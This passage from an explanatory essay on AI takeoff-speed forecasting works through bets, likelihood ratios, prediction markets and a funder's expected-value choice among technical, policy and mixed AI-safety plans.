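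| AI does more and more of the research, which still runs at less than twice its old speed | Fits both |
| The capabilities index keeps rising at a steady rate | Fits both |
| AI outperforms the best people in one more field | Fits both |

Some of these results would need careful interpretation. Christiano expects a jump when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had worked on, so a new idea is stronger evidence for a fast takeoff if many well-funded teams had been looking for it. He also said that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and later changed course. If a law held research back for several years, a jump after its repeal would therefore be poor evidence about how AI develops without such a law.

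### Designing a better bet

Suppose two forecasters want to bet on the first result in the table. They might ask whether, before the end of 2029, an independent auditor will find that research at a leading AI company ran at least twice as fast as in 2025 for twelve consecutive months. The forecaster who expects a gradual takeoff gives this a 60% probability. The other gives it 20%, because she expects either little acceleration by then or a takeoff too fast for twelve such months to pass.

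If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 in favour of the gradual forecaster, and an onlooker who started at even odds would move to a probability of 0.75 that the gradual forecaster is right. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 in favour of the other forecaster, and she would move to 0.33. She would learn something from either result, whereas she could learn much from the olympiad bet only if the AI won. The forecasters should still agree in advance how the auditor will measure speed, and cancel the bet if a law or a deliberate pause holds the research back.

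They can also arrange the bet so that the person who expects a catastrophe gets paid first. Christiano gives a 25% chance to four years of rapid growth before 2045, so he could pay Yudkowsky $100 now in return for a promise of $400 if the growth occurs. Ignoring interest, Christiano would break even on average by his own estimate. Someone who gave the growth only a 5% chance would expect to pay back $20 on average, and would have the $100 while it was still useful. This only works if the borrower is able and willing to pay two decades later.

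Prediction markets don't remove the problem of waiting. Soon after the olympiad market opened, one participant bet it down from 58% to 40%. He thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would tie up his money for years. The price of a distant event can stay wrong because traders would rather bet on something that pays sooner. A market can also be uncertain close to the deadline. A copy of this one from before the 2025 contest shows a 45% chance of gold.

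### Choosing a plan before the results arrive

A funder may have to spend her budget long before any of these tests produces a result. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander advises preparing for both kinds of takeoff. Whether she can follow that advice depends on how well a mixed plan works.

Suppose the funder can choose among three plans and has estimated how much good each would do. The technical plan funds safety methods that must be ready before a fast takeoff. The policy plan funds people and institutions that can steer government during a gradual one. The mixed plan funds work that is useful in both, such as training researchers who can also advise governments. The two forecasters from earlier have given her their credences in a fast takeoff, one third and 0.9, which average 0.617.

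| Plan | Good done if takeoff is fast | Good done if takeoff is gradual | Expected good at 1/3 | Expected good at 0.617 | Expected good at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Policy | 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Mixed | 8 | 6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The mixed plan is second best whichever way takeoff goes. The first forecaster would choose the policy plan and the second would choose the technical plan, but at their average credence the mixed plan is best. It is best for any credence between about 0.36 and 0.71. The geometric mean of the forecasters' odds gives 0.68, which is also in this range, so the funder doesn't need to decide between averaging the credences and taking the geometric mean of the odds. Multiplying the odds gives 0.82, at which the technical plan is best.

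Now suppose instead that the mixed plan splits the money between two teams, and that each team needs most of the budget to accomplish much. The plan might then do 5 units of good if takeoff is fast and 4 if it is gradual. This is still second best in each case, but at a credence of 0.617 in a fast takeoff, its expected good is 4.6, compared with 6.6 for the technical plan. The mixed plan isn't the best choice at any credence. If the funder thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than a gradual one, the technical plan is better, and otherwise the policy plan is at least as good. So she can't avoid the disagreement by dividing her money, and has to decide which takeoff she thinks is more likely.

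She might prefer to wait for a test. Suppose she is considering the first mixed plan, which does 8 or 6 units of good. As in the olympiad bet, the test has a 16% chance of coming out positive if takeoff will be fast and an 8% chance if it will be gradual. A positive result would raise her credence from 0.617 to 0.76, and she would switch to the technical plan. After a negative result, she would keep the mixed plan. Because a positive result is unlikely, the test would increase her expected good by only 0.04, or about 0.6%. She should wait only if the delay would reduce her expected good by less than that.

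She would gain about 7% from a test that comes out positive 75% of the time if takeoff will be fast and 25% of the time if it will be gradual. That could justify a short delay if the work would be nearly as useful a few months later. But if training researchers takes several years, she may lose more than 7% by waiting. In that case, she should begin with the mixed plan and decide now which results would make her move money to one of the other plans.
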